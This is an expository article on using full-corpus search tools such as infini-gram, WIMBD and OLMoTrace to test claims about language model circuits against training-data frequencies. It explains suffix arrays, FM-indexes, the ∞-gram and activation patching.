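# Using Full-Corpus Search (infini-gram, WIMBD, OLMoTrace) to Test Claims About Language Model Circuits

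## What corpus counts can say about a model's inner workings

A language model learns from a large body of text, and for some models anyone can download that text. Full-corpus search tools index this text, up to trillions of words and word-pieces, and return how often a string occurs and which documents contain it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use these tools to check their explanations. For example, if they propose that part of a model stores common phrases, they can look up how often those phrases appear in the training text.

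One of the tools, infini-gram, began with a question about proverbs. Jiacheng Liu had designed a test called Memo Trap with Alisa Liu. One item asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow", so the model has to choose "heavy" over "fonder". In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the test on model series from several laboratories, and most series did worse as the models grew. They attributed this to larger models relying more on what they absorbed in training and less on the instruction in the prompt.

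Liu wanted to know whether this persistence was stronger for phrases that appeared more often in the model's training text. This required counting phrases in hundreds of billions of words, and no convenient tool could do it, so he built an index. His findings on memorised phrases never became a paper, but some months later he and a colleague, Sewon Min, decided to turn the index into a general engine for counting text. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports that the engine had served over 800 million queries by October 2025.

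### Tokens, n-grams and the pretraining corpus

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text a model reads, a word or part of a word. "Heart" may be one token, while "hippopotamus" takes several. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that define it) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. A fixed program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens, so a text's token count depends on which tokeniser is used. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports 380 billion tokens for the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports 286 billion, using a tokeniser that splits text roughly into words.

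An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. One token is a unigram and two are a bigram; "makes the heart" is a 3-gram if each word is a single token. The oldest kind of language model does nothing but count n-grams:

P(next token | preceding tokens) = count(preceding tokens + next token) / count(preceding tokens)

Suppose "makes the heart grow" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "fonder" follows it 900 times. The estimated probability of "fonder" after that phrase is then 0.9. Liu and colleagues built a model that makes such estimates using the longest stretch of preceding text found anywhere in the corpus. It gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents. So when a neural model completes a phrase, a stored statistic is always a possible explanation.

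The pretraining corpus is the text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. Recent open corpora typically hold between 3 and 15 trillion tokens, according to Liu, and most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Researchers can compare these to see when a given ability or internal structure appeared.

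### Circuits and activation patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks (small networks) transform the information at each position separately. A circuit is a small subgraph of these components and their connections that reproduces a particular behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, the induction circuit. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C, because C followed B last time. One attention head, the previous-token head, writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. Another, the induction head, works from the second B, finds the position with that trace and predicts the token there. In the models of one well-known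 study, early checkpoints predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from the earlier A B. The ability to use it appeared abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training.

The usual way to find out which heads matter is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation (the numbers a component puts out for a given text) with one from another input to see whether the model's output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the method into three runs.

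1. In the clean run the model processes a prompt such as A B C D … A B C, where the right answer is D, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupt run the model processes a changed prompt that lacks the needed signal. The earlier A B C D might give way to unrelated tokens.
3. In the patch run the researcher repeats one of the two runs but swaps in a single component's activation from the other.

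Putting a component's corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If the score for D drops, the answer depended on it. To test whether the component is sufficient to bring D back, we put its clean activation into the corrupt run. The size of the effect is the score before the swap minus the score after it. Circuits found this way explain only part of a model's behaviour, typically 60–80% of the variance according to Barez and colleagues.

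### How a count can contradict a circuit

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. The training text is useful here because an explanation of a component often implies something about what that text contains.

If a component stores word pairs, so that "San" leads the model to predict "Francisco", the model can only have learned those pairs from its corpus. The component's contribution should therefore be large for frequent pairs, small for rare ones, and close to zero for pairs that never occur. Researchers can look up these counts with full-corpus search. If the contribution is just as large for pairs that never occur as for frequent ones, the explanation is wrong, or at best badly incomplete.

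The induction circuit implies the opposite. It copies whatever token followed the current one earlier in the prompt, so it should work even on pairs of tokens that were never adjacent in the corpus. If its effect rose steeply with bigram counts, a researcher would have reason to suspect that stored pairs were producing part of that effect.

A clear mismatch with corpus counts is strong evidence against an explanation, but a match is fairly weak support because many other properties of words correlate with frequency. Common words tend to be short, need fewer tokens and appear in more kinds of document. A component that responded to any of these properties would pass a test based on counts alone.

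Internal differences can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for the copying task from prompts of common tokens and from prompts of rare ones. The circuits had visibly different connections, but further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. Comparing the connections alone would have suggested separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

### Three claims about frequency

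When a paper reports that a model "tracks frequency", it may be making any of three claims.

**Behaviour follows frequency.** The model's answers are more accurate, or more resistant to change, on strings that are common in the corpus. Testing this requires only the model's outputs and corpus counts. Liu's question about proverbs was of this kind.

**Some quantity measured inside the model rises and falls with the corpus counts.** For example, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" appear together and how well a simple linear map captures how the model gets from one to the other.

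To say that frequency caused a component is to say that, if the corpus had contained fewer of the relevant strings, the component would not have formed, or would have formed later or more weakly. Counting strings in a finished corpus cannot show whether this is true, and neither can patching a finished model. Barez and colleagues make this point about the induction head. Removing it from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not why it formed. The strongest evidence would come from changing the training data and training again, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost.

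Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. If the model represents rare words poorly before they reach the circuit that does the task, accuracy could rise with frequency even though the circuit treats every input alike. A component's behavior could also correlate with frequency because both depend on something else. Famous cities, for example, are mentioned often, but they also appear in explicit sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and those sentences may matter more than the number of mentions.

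### An early result on arithmetic

The best-known early evidence for the behavioural claim concerns multiplication. OpenAI's researchers had argued that GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised its arithmetic, because exact phrases of the form "NUM1 plus NUM2" were rare in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) instead examined how often the individual numbers occur.

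"Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning" tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and two smaller relatives, all trained on the Pile. The study counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appears in that corpus. The models were shown a few worked examples and then asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. GPT-J's accuracy on questions starting with 23 differed from its accuracy on those starting with 24 by more than 20 percentage points, although a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well on both.

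To summarise the effect they defined a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication with two worked examples, average accuracy was 35.9% and the gap was 77.6 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

Converting decades to years was the one exception. The task means adding a zero, and with eight worked examples GPT-J got 99.6% right with no gap. Razeghi and colleagues thought the task was probably easy enough for the model to generalise, but said they might have counted the wrong thing.

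These models are small by today's standards, so the figures don't show how well current systems multiply, but the method and its limits still apply. The paper states, "We are not making a causal claim here." The caution is warranted because numbers differ in more than frequency. For example, 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply by.

The result also doesn't identify the mechanism. GPT-J might have stored a patchy multiplication table with the common entries filled in, or it might have run a general procedure that worked badly on poorly represented numbers. Either would produce a gap. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, which slightly favours the table. But common numbers appear near everything more often, so this is weak evidence. Separating the two explanations would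 require looking inside the model.

### What the search tools return

Razeghi and colleagues ran their own large computing job to get counts for one class of strings. The newer tools make such counts routine. Infini-gram returns the occurrence count of a string of tokens, which is the number of times it appears in the corpus, including repeats within a document. It can also return the probability of each possible next token, or the documents that contain the string. A count takes under 20 milliseconds on average, and the original indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. WIMBD, a toolkit from Elazar and colleagues, can return document frequency, the number of documents that contain a string at least once. It also accepts combined queries ("this term and that one") and computes statistics for a whole corpus, such as its most common n-grams or its share of duplicate documents.

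OLMoTrace starts from a model's response rather than a search string supplied by the user. It finds the longer and more distinctive stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, and shows documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version that searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. They also warn against assuming that the retrieved documents caused the output.

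Liu sorts models into three tiers: proprietary models, which are available only through a website or programming interface; open-weight models, which can be downloaded but without their training data; and fully open models, which come with both weights and data. Patching requires the weights and counting requires the corpus, so a test that combines them needs a model whose weights and corpus are both public. This is why studies keep using the same few models, namely GPT-J and the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

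A similar corpus is a poor substitute for a model's actual training data. RedPajama, for example, is a public attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, but Elazar and colleagues mark the match as inexact. A string missing from RedPajama may well have been in LLaMA's training data. For systems such as GPT-4, whose developers have disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data, researchers have no corpus to search, and findings about circuits and frequency in open models apply only by analogy.

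## How the search indexes count and find text

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so these tools read the corpus once and build an index that makes later lookups fast. Infini-gram builds a suffix array. Its successor, infini-gram mini, builds a related, compressed index called an FM-index, and WIMBD's search tool uses an inverted index, the structure most ordinary search engines use. The type of index determines whether a count refers to tokens or characters, and to occurrences or documents.

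### The suffix array

A suffix of a string is everything from some position to the end. Liu and colleagues use the string "aabaca" as their example. If we number the positions from 0, the suffix at position 2 is "baca" and the suffix at position 5 is just "a". There are six positions and so six suffixes, which go into alphabetical order like this:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
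| 0 | a | 5 |
| 1 | aabaca | 0 |
| 2 | abaca | 1 |
| 3 | aca | 3 |
| 4 | baca | 2 |
| 5 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The index doesn't store the suffixes themselves, because a program can read each one from the original string using its starting position.

Counting the letter "a" takes three steps.

1. Find the first rank whose suffix begins with "a". This is rank 0.
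2. Find the next rank whose suffix does not begin with "a". This is rank 4, "baca".
3. Subtract the first from the second. The answer is 4 − 0 = 4, and the string does contain four a's.

For "ab" the two ranks are 2 and 3, so it occurs once. Both searches for "bb" end at rank 5, where it would go if it occurred, so its count is zero.

The subtraction works because alphabetical order puts all the suffixes that begin with a given string, such as "ab", in one unbroken block. Each occurrence of "ab" starts exactly one suffix, so the size of the block equals the number of occurrences. Overlapping occurrences count separately, so "aa" occurs twice in "aaa".

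A program can find either end of the block by binary search. It looks at the middle of the suffix array, checks whether the query sorts before or after the suffix there, discards the wrong half and repeats. For N entries this takes about log₂ N steps. That is 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and doubling the corpus adds only one more. Each step may compare up to L symbols, where L is the length of the query, so the simplest version needs up to L × log N comparisons. With extra bookkeeping about how much of the query has already matched, the cost falls to O(L + log N), the figure that Liu and colleagues give. (The O means that the time grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor.)

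The entries in the block are starting positions, so the same search that counts a string also finds every place where it occurs.

### Infini-gram

Infini-gram applies this method to tokens instead of letters. It converts the corpus into one long list of token numbers, each stored in two bytes. Two bytes can hold 65,536 values, and one of these marks the boundary between documents, so the tokeniser's vocabulary can have at most 65,535 entries. The suffix array holds one five-byte pointer per token, so the whole index takes seven bytes per token.

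Consider the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, one of the Allen Institute's open models. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the public search service, the indexed data comes to 4.61 trillion tokens. The index size is then:

- token list: 4.61 trillion × 2 bytes = 9.2 TB
- suffix array: 4.61 trillion × 5 bytes = 23.1 TB
- total: 32.3 TB

This fits on a modest set of disks but not in the memory of an ordinary server. Sorting the suffixes involves constantly jumping around the token list, so the list has to be in memory while the program builds the index. Infini-gram therefore splits a large corpus into shards and builds a separate suffix array for each.

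Infini-gram's guide *Indexing Custom Datasets* sets two limits on shard size. A shard can't exceed 2³⁹ tokens (about 550 billion), the most a five-byte pointer can address, or 0.4 tokens per byte of memory, which is 400 billion tokens on a machine with 1 TB. On such a machine, the OLMo 2 data would need at least 12 shards. Temporary files take another 12N/S bytes, where N is the number of tokens and S is the number of shards. With 12 shards, this adds 4.6 TB, for a total of about 37 TB of disk space.

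Liu and colleagues needed about 48 hours to index the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama on one machine with 128 processors and 1 TB of memory. At the same speed, the OLMo 2 data would take a little under a week. In *Cascade*, Khan and Pandey (2026) moved the sorting to a graphics processor and built the same kind of index 3.0 to 8.2 times faster. Indexing a deduplicated version of the Pile with 238 billion tokens took 37 minutes instead of 134 on the same server. Faster indexing helps interpretability researchers because each tokeniser needs its own index, even for the same text.

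Khan and Pandey also point out that when infini-gram merges sorted pieces of a shard, it compares suffixes only on their first 50,000 tokens. All seven corpora in the study contain longer repeats than that (one passage of 2.2 million tokens appears twice in the deduplicated Pile), so some suffixes may end up in the wrong order. This should not change the counts for queries shorter than 50,000 tokens, because two suffixes that agree on their first 50,000 tokens either both match such a query or both fail to. In Khan and Pandey's tests, with queries of up to 1,000 tokens, infini-gram and the exact index gave the same counts on every batch.

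The index stays on disk during a search, which needs little memory and no graphics processor. The search spends most of its time fetching data from the disk and very little comparing tokens, so the length of the query hardly affects search time. On RedPajama, Liu and colleagues measured average times of 9 milliseconds for a single token, 20 for a bigram and 19 for a string of 1,000 tokens. Frequency also hardly affects search time, because the two ends of a block are about as easy to find whether it holds ten entries or ten million.

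If an index has several shards, the program searches each one and adds up the counts. Counts from separate corpora can be added the same way, as long as the corpora don't overlap and use the same tokeniser. Someone with one index for a whole corpus and another for the computer code in it can also subtract the code count from the total to find how often a string occurs outside code, without building a third index.

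Infini-gram retrieves documents using a small additional file that lists where each one begins. It takes a pointer from the block of matches and uses the file to find which document contains that position. Without the file, it would have to read in both directions until it reached a boundary marker, which could be far away because some documents are as long as 20 million tokens.

### From counts to predictions: the ∞-gram

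In symbols, the n-gram estimate from the previous section is

Pₙ(wᵢ | wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = cnt(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ) / cnt(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the token at position i and cnt is the occurrence count. A small n ignores most of the preceding text. With a large n, the exact context has often never occurred, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Storage was a further obstacle for older systems, which kept a table of every n-gram and its count. For RedPajama, the table of 5-grams alone would take 28 TB. A suffix array can count strings of any length on request, so it needs no such table.

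This allowed Liu and colleagues to let n vary. Their model from the previous section, the ∞-gram (read "infinity-gram"), uses the same formula, but for each prediction it sets n to the largest value for which the context occurs at least once:

n = max { n′ between 1 and i : cnt(wᵢ₋ₙ′₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁) > 0 }

Infini-gram backs off to the longest suffix of the preceding text that exists in the corpus. This suffix is the context of the n-gram and has n − 1 tokens.

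Suppose the whole corpus is "aabaca", each letter is a token, and the text so far is "cab". That string never occurs in the corpus, but its last two letters, "ab", occur once, followed by "a". The estimate for "a" is therefore cnt(aba) / cnt(ab) = 1/1 = 1, with n = 3, and every other letter gets zero.

Older backoff methods would avoid giving those other letters a probability of zero. For "b", they would keep shortening the context until they found one that "b" had followed, and here they would end up with its overall frequency, 1/6. The estimates for different letters then come from different contexts and can add up to more than 1, so they need a correction. The ∞-gram's context depends only on the preceding text, so it is the same for every letter, and the probabilities add up to 1 without correction.

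In a real corpus, the contexts can be long and specific. Liu and colleagues found the phrase "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" 42 times in a trillion-token corpus, and the next token was always "Approach", which completes the title of a textbook.

The ∞-gram's 47% accuracy on human-written text comes from a test on 50 documents from each section of the Pile's validation set, with every document cut to 1,024 tokens. The researchers used the Pile's training set as the corpus, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. A 5-gram model built from the same data predicted only 29% of tokens correctly. When the matching context was at least 15 tokens long, the ∞-gram was right over 75% of the time. How often that context occurred in the corpus made little difference.

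The ∞-gram was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names once they had begun. It was much worse at recalling facts, such as producing the first token of a name. These results give circuit researchers a rough idea of which predictions need an explanation beyond stored text.

Neural models don't simply reproduce these statistics, even for their own training text. Liu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of prediction:

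P = λP∞ + (1 − λ)P_neural

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. GPT-J's perplexity on the Pile's test set fell from 6.51 to 5.85, although GPT-J had been trained on the Pile itself. So a high count in the corpus doesn't guarantee that the model has absorbed the pattern.

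In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues had several models write text by always choosing the most probable next token, then checked how often the ∞-gram predicted the same token. Agreement should rise steadily as the matching context gets longer, but for Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, it dropped sharply at n = 20, 24, 28 and 32. The regular spacing makes chance an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspected the positional embeddings, which give a model information about each token's position, but they didn't test this.

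### Infini-gram mini and the FM-index

An index that uses seven bytes per token takes up more space than the text it covers, which is a serious problem for Common Crawl's petabyte or so (about 1,000 TB) of text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes. It compresses the text as it indexes it, and the result takes 44% of the space of the original corpus.

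We add an end marker, $, which sorts before every letter, to "aabaca". Next to each sorted suffix, we write the letter that comes just before it in the string. The suffix that is the whole string has no letter before it, so we write $ next to it.

| Row | Sorted suffix | Preceding letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ | a |
| 1 | a$ | c |
| 2 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | baca$ | a |
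| 6 | ca$ | a |

The right-hand column, "ac$abaa", is called the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the string. It holds the string's letters in a different order, and it is enough to count how often any query, such as "aca", occurs by working backwards from the query's last letter.

1. The suffixes that begin with the final "a" fill rows 1 to 4.
2. The letters before them are c, $, a and b. One of these is "c", so "ca" occurs once. Its suffix is in row 6.
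3. The letter before row 6 is "a", so "aca" also occurs once.

The second step requires getting from the "c" in the right-hand column to row 6. The first "c" in the column belongs to the first row that begins with "c", the second "c" to the second such row, and so on. In general, a letter x in row i of the column leads to row C[x] + rank(x, i), where C[x] is the number of letters in the whole string that sort before x, and rank(x, i) is the number of x's above row i in the column. For the "c" in row 1, six letters sort before "c" (the marker, four a's and a "b") and no other "c" is above it, so it leads to row 6 + 0 = 6.

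A program can also repeat this step to walk backwards through the string and rebuild it. Infini-gram mini can therefore store the column instead of the original text. It compresses the column with a wavelet tree, a structure that gives frequent letters shorter codes and still lets a program count letters quickly. The compressed column takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text instead of 8. The index also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array. If a match's entry is missing, the program walks backwards from the match until it reaches a stored entry, then adds the number of steps to the position in that entry.

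The smaller index is slower to search. A search takes at least one step per character of the query, and each step may involve several reads from disk. On the Pile, Xu and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds for a query of 10 bytes and 4.8 seconds for one of 1,000 bytes. On DCLM-baseline, a web corpus of 16.7 TB in 25 shards, a 1,000-byte query took 25 seconds. At these speeds, counting a few hundred strings is practical, but counting a million would be slow.

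Liu says that infini-gram mini needs 12 times less storage than the original infini-gram, but the published sizes suggest a smaller saving. For the Pile's 383 billion tokens, the original index comes to 2.7 TB at seven bytes per token. The infini-gram mini index takes 0.59 TB, which is between four and five times less. The factor of 12 seems to assume a suffix array over individual bytes, which would need about six bytes for every byte of text.

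Infini-gram mini searches raw UTF-8 text without a tokeniser, so queries can begin or end in the middle of a word, whereas infini-gram finds only matches that line up with token boundaries. The corpora listed in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* total 83 TB of text in 37 TB of index files. They include the Pile, DCLM-baseline and seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Most of this text is web data that no particular model is known to have trained on in that form. The Pile index is the most useful for testing claims about circuits because it covers the training data of GPT-J and some of the Pythia models.

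### WIMBD

A researcher can use a suffix array to look up a specific string, but it is less suited to finding the most common strings in a corpus. For this, WIMBD has a separate counting component that reads through the whole corpus using map-reduce. Many processors each count their own portion of the text (the map step), and the program then merges their results (the reduce step).

Elazar and colleagues' tool, WIMBD, counts in two ways. When there are few possible values, as with document lengths or web domains, it keeps an exact table in memory. A large corpus contains too many different 10-grams for this, so WIMBD uses a hash function to convert each one into a slot number in a table of fixed size. Two 10-grams sometimes get the same slot, and WIMBD then adds their counts together, so a hashed count can be too high but not too low. Larger tables make these collisions rarer.

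WIMBD also uses hashes to find duplicate documents. To check for collisions here, the researchers repeated the count with a different random seed, and the count did not change for any of the more than seven billion hashes across the ten corpora.

In the Pile, the most common 10-gram is a dash repeated ten times. This is partly because n-grams overlap, so a single dividing line of 20 dashes contains 11 of these 10-grams if each dash is one token. An uncleaned list of the most frequent n-grams is therefore a poor guide to which phrases a model is likely to have learned.

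WIMBD's other component is a search tool built on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. Elasticsearch uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Suppose a corpus has three documents:

1. "Paris is in France."
2. "Paris is a town in Texas."
3. "France borders Spain, and France borders Italy."

The entry for "Paris" is then 1, 2 and the entry for "France" is 1, 3. To find documents that contain both words, the engine takes the numbers that appear in both lists, here only 1. The length of a word's list is its document frequency, which is 2 for "France" although the word occurs three times.

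An inverted index handles Boolean queries well, which combine terms with "and" or "or". In WIMBD, "and" covers the whole document, so two names can match even if they are thousands of words apart. Infini-gram also accepts "and", but only counts terms within a set distance of each other. The two tools can therefore give quite different co-occurrence counts for the same pair of names, so any reported count should include the definition used.

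Inverted indexes also work at the scale of recent models. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes an Elasticsearch index for the training data of Apertus, a family of fully open models. The index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens, so a string missing from it could still appear in the other 43%.

### Which tools are available

Anyone can query infini-gram over the internet, but *InfiniSearch* (2026) reports that the indexes behind WIMBD and an earlier tool for the ROOTS corpus are either no longer public or require users to host them. It describes infini-gram's index as the only public, searchable one of a pretraining corpus at this scale, although infini-gram mini also has a public service.

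Infini-gram's documentation lists indexes for OLMo 2's data but not for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the newer OLMo 3 models. *The COUNT* (2026) partly fills this gap by releasing n-gram counts from the full Dolma 3 pretraining corpus. These counts are enough for tests based on frequency, but researchers still need an index to read the matching documents.

The tools in the table below search for exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends suffix-array search to passages with similar wording, at the same scale.

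| Tool | Unit matched | What it returns | Exact or approximate | Corpora covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Tokens | Occurrence counts, next-token probabilities, documents | Exact counts for single strings; estimates for some queries on frequent strings | Pile, C4, RedPajama, Dolma, DCLM-baseline, OLMo 2 training data | 7 bytes per token; up to about 20 milliseconds per count |
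| infini-gram mini | Characters | Occurrence counts, documents | Exact | Pile, DCLM-baseline, Common Crawl from January to July 2025 | 44% of the text size; from milliseconds to 25 seconds per count |
| WIMBD, counting | Words or tokens; whole documents for duplicates | Corpus statistics, most common n-grams, duplicates | Exact for small sets of values; hashed counts can be too high | Ten corpora, including the Pile, C4 and RedPajama | A full pass over the corpus |
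| WIMBD, search | Words and phrases | Document frequency, Boolean matches, documents | Exact matching | Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, among others | About twice the text size; users host their own index |
| OLMoTrace | Stretches of tokens from a model's response | Training documents that contain them | Exact matching | Training data of OLMo models | About 4.5 seconds per response |

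## Turning a claim about a circuit into a prediction about counts

The claim that a component "stores common word pairs" is too vague to test against a corpus. A researcher first has to choose a model with a searchable corpus, a type of count, a measurement inside the model and a set of controls. Any of these choices can change the result, so it is safest to make them before looking at the data.

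### Choosing a model and its corpus

| Model | Pretraining corpus | Public infini-gram index | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | The Pile | 383 billion tokens | Order of the training text unavailable |
| Pythia | The Pile | Same index | Many checkpoints; order of the training text known |
| OLMo 7B (April 2024) | Dolma 1.7 | 2.6 trillion tokens | Checkpoints available; researchers can rebuild the training batches |
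| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.6 trillion tokens | Index omits the last stage of training |
| OLMo 3 | Dolma 3 | None | Text and checkpoints available for download |

Pythia is often the most convenient choice. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and because the order of the training text is known, a researcher can work out what text each checkpoint had been trained on. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses Pythia for this reason. A second set of Pythia models was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, which the public index doesn't match.

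OLMo 2 is newer, and its corpus is about twelve times larger. Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that the OLMo 2 models finish training with a short stage on a separate mix of text, which the index of OLMo-mix-1124 leaves out. Infini-gram also lists an index for the 13B Instruct model that is 35 billion tokens larger. This index presumably includes the later stages, but it may also include chat data that the base model was never trained on.

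Using the wrong corpus is an avoidable error. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) takes its phrase counts for OLMo 2 from Dolma 1.7 and describes the resulting rates as approximate. OLMo 2's own training mix has a public index, so there is little reason to use a substitute.

Claims about OLMo 3's internal features are harder to test because its training data has no infini-gram index. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the text and checkpoints for every stage of training, and Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* page offers sparse autoencoders that David Chanin released for the 7B model in May 2026. A sparse autoencoder expresses a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) also lacked an index for OLMo 3 when they measured token frequencies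 in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*.

OLMoTrace works with OLMo 3, but it can't count a string the researcher chooses. When the software developer Simon Willison asked the model about himself, the documents OLMoTrace highlighted were unrelated to him.

Without an existing index, a researcher can use the n-gram counts from *The COUNT*, build a new index, or scan the text directly for a fixed list of terms. A new index of 6 trillion tokens would take about 42 TB at seven bytes per token. Merullo and colleagues searched 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors, so scanning Dolma 3 should take about three days. All three methods would miss some text if they covered only the pretraining corpus, because the 7B model was later trained on another 150 billion tokens.

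### Choosing the count

| Claim about the component | Count to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It treats rare tokens differently from common ones | Unigram count | "heart" |
| It stores a fixed phrase | n-gram count | "makes the heart grow fonder" |
| It predicts the next token from the current one | Conditional probability | count("San Francisco") / count("San") |
| It helps recall a fact | Co-occurrence count | "France" and "Paris" in the same passage |

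An n-gram count is easy to confuse with a conditional probability. Suppose "the dog" occurs a million times in a corpus and "guide dog" only 100,000 times. Because "the" is so common, "dog" follows it only 0.1% of the time, whereas "dog" follows "guide" 30% of the time. A component that predicts the next token should therefore favour "dog" more strongly after "guide", but a test based on raw bigram counts would predict a stronger preference after "the".

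The choice of count can change the strength of the correlation. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between pair counts and the quality of their linear maps from subjects to objects, but only 0.66 with the subject's count alone and 0.59 with the object's. If they had counted only single names, they couldn't have told whether the pairing mattered. The higher correlation for pairs still doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the model represents famous things better, because famous subjects also tend to appear in frequent pairs.

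### Co-occurrence as a stand-in for a stated fact

A text can state a fact in many ways, such as "Paris is the capital of France", "France's capital, Paris" or "Paris became the French capital". No single string covers them all, so researchers usually count how often the fact's subject and object appear near each other and treat this as the number of times the text states the fact.

People usually support this shortcut by citing *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), which matched the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles with facts from Wikidata, a database of subject-relation-object triples. One of its methods marked a fact as stated whenever the fact's subject and object appeared in the same sentence, including as pronouns. At least five crowdworkers judged each of 2,600 matches from this and two other methods. The same-sentence method was right 88% of the time.

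The average hides large differences between relations:

| Relation | Share of same-sentence matches that stated the fact |
|---|---|
| date of birth | 100% |
| located in | 95% |
| spouse | 75% |
| capital | 40% |
| shares border with | 14% |

"Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" mentions a country and its capital without stating that Dublin is the capital. Likewise, two countries can appear in one sentence for many reasons other than a shared border. The shortcut works best when there is one obvious reason to mention the two things together, as with a person and a date of birth.

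Merullo and colleagues describe the approximation as quite accurate and cite T-REx. This is reasonable on average, but the approximation is among the least accurate for capitals, which are their running example. They also counted a pair whenever both names appeared in the same training sequence, which can be much longer than a sentence, and most of their text came from the web rather than Wikipedia. Both differences probably lower the share of matches that state the fact.

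How much this matters depends on whether the error is constant. If 40% of co-occurrences state the fact for every country, each natural-log count is too high by 0.9 and the correlation across countries stays the same. If the share varies between countries, the correlation can change. Paris, for example, may appear alongside France in many articles about tourism, while a lesser-known capital may appear with its country mainly in articles about government. Between relations, the T-REx figures imply errors of up to a factor of seven. An error that large could easily change the order of relations with similar counts, but it isn't enough to explain the difference between a relation whose pairs co-occur 21 times on average and one whose pairs co-occur thousands of times.

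One remedy is to also require a word for the relation, so that a match needs "France", "Paris" and "capital". In T-REx this raised accuracy for both capitals and borders to 100%. But it cut total matches from 11.1 million to 1.2 million, so the counts miss many statements that express the relation in other words.

Names can also be ambiguous. A plain string search for "Dante" would pick up other people called Dante as well as the poet. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) handles this with entity-linking software, which identifies the person or place a name refers to. For the question of where Dante was born, the study counted documents that mention both the poet and the city of Florence.

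### Choosing what to measure inside the model

The most direct measurement is a component's contribution to the output score. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(a) = e^(s_a) / (sum of e^s over all tokens)

where s_a is the score of token a. If we compare two tokens, a and b, the sum cancels and leaves

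s_a − s_b = ln P(a) − ln P(b) = ln [P(a) / P(b)]

A difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so we can use corpus counts to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes each token's score from the final total. A researcher can therefore pass one component's output through the same last step to see how much it adds to each score. That step includes a rescaling that depends on the whole total, and researchers usually hold this rescaling fixed. The method doesn't measure the effects a component has by changing the input to later components.

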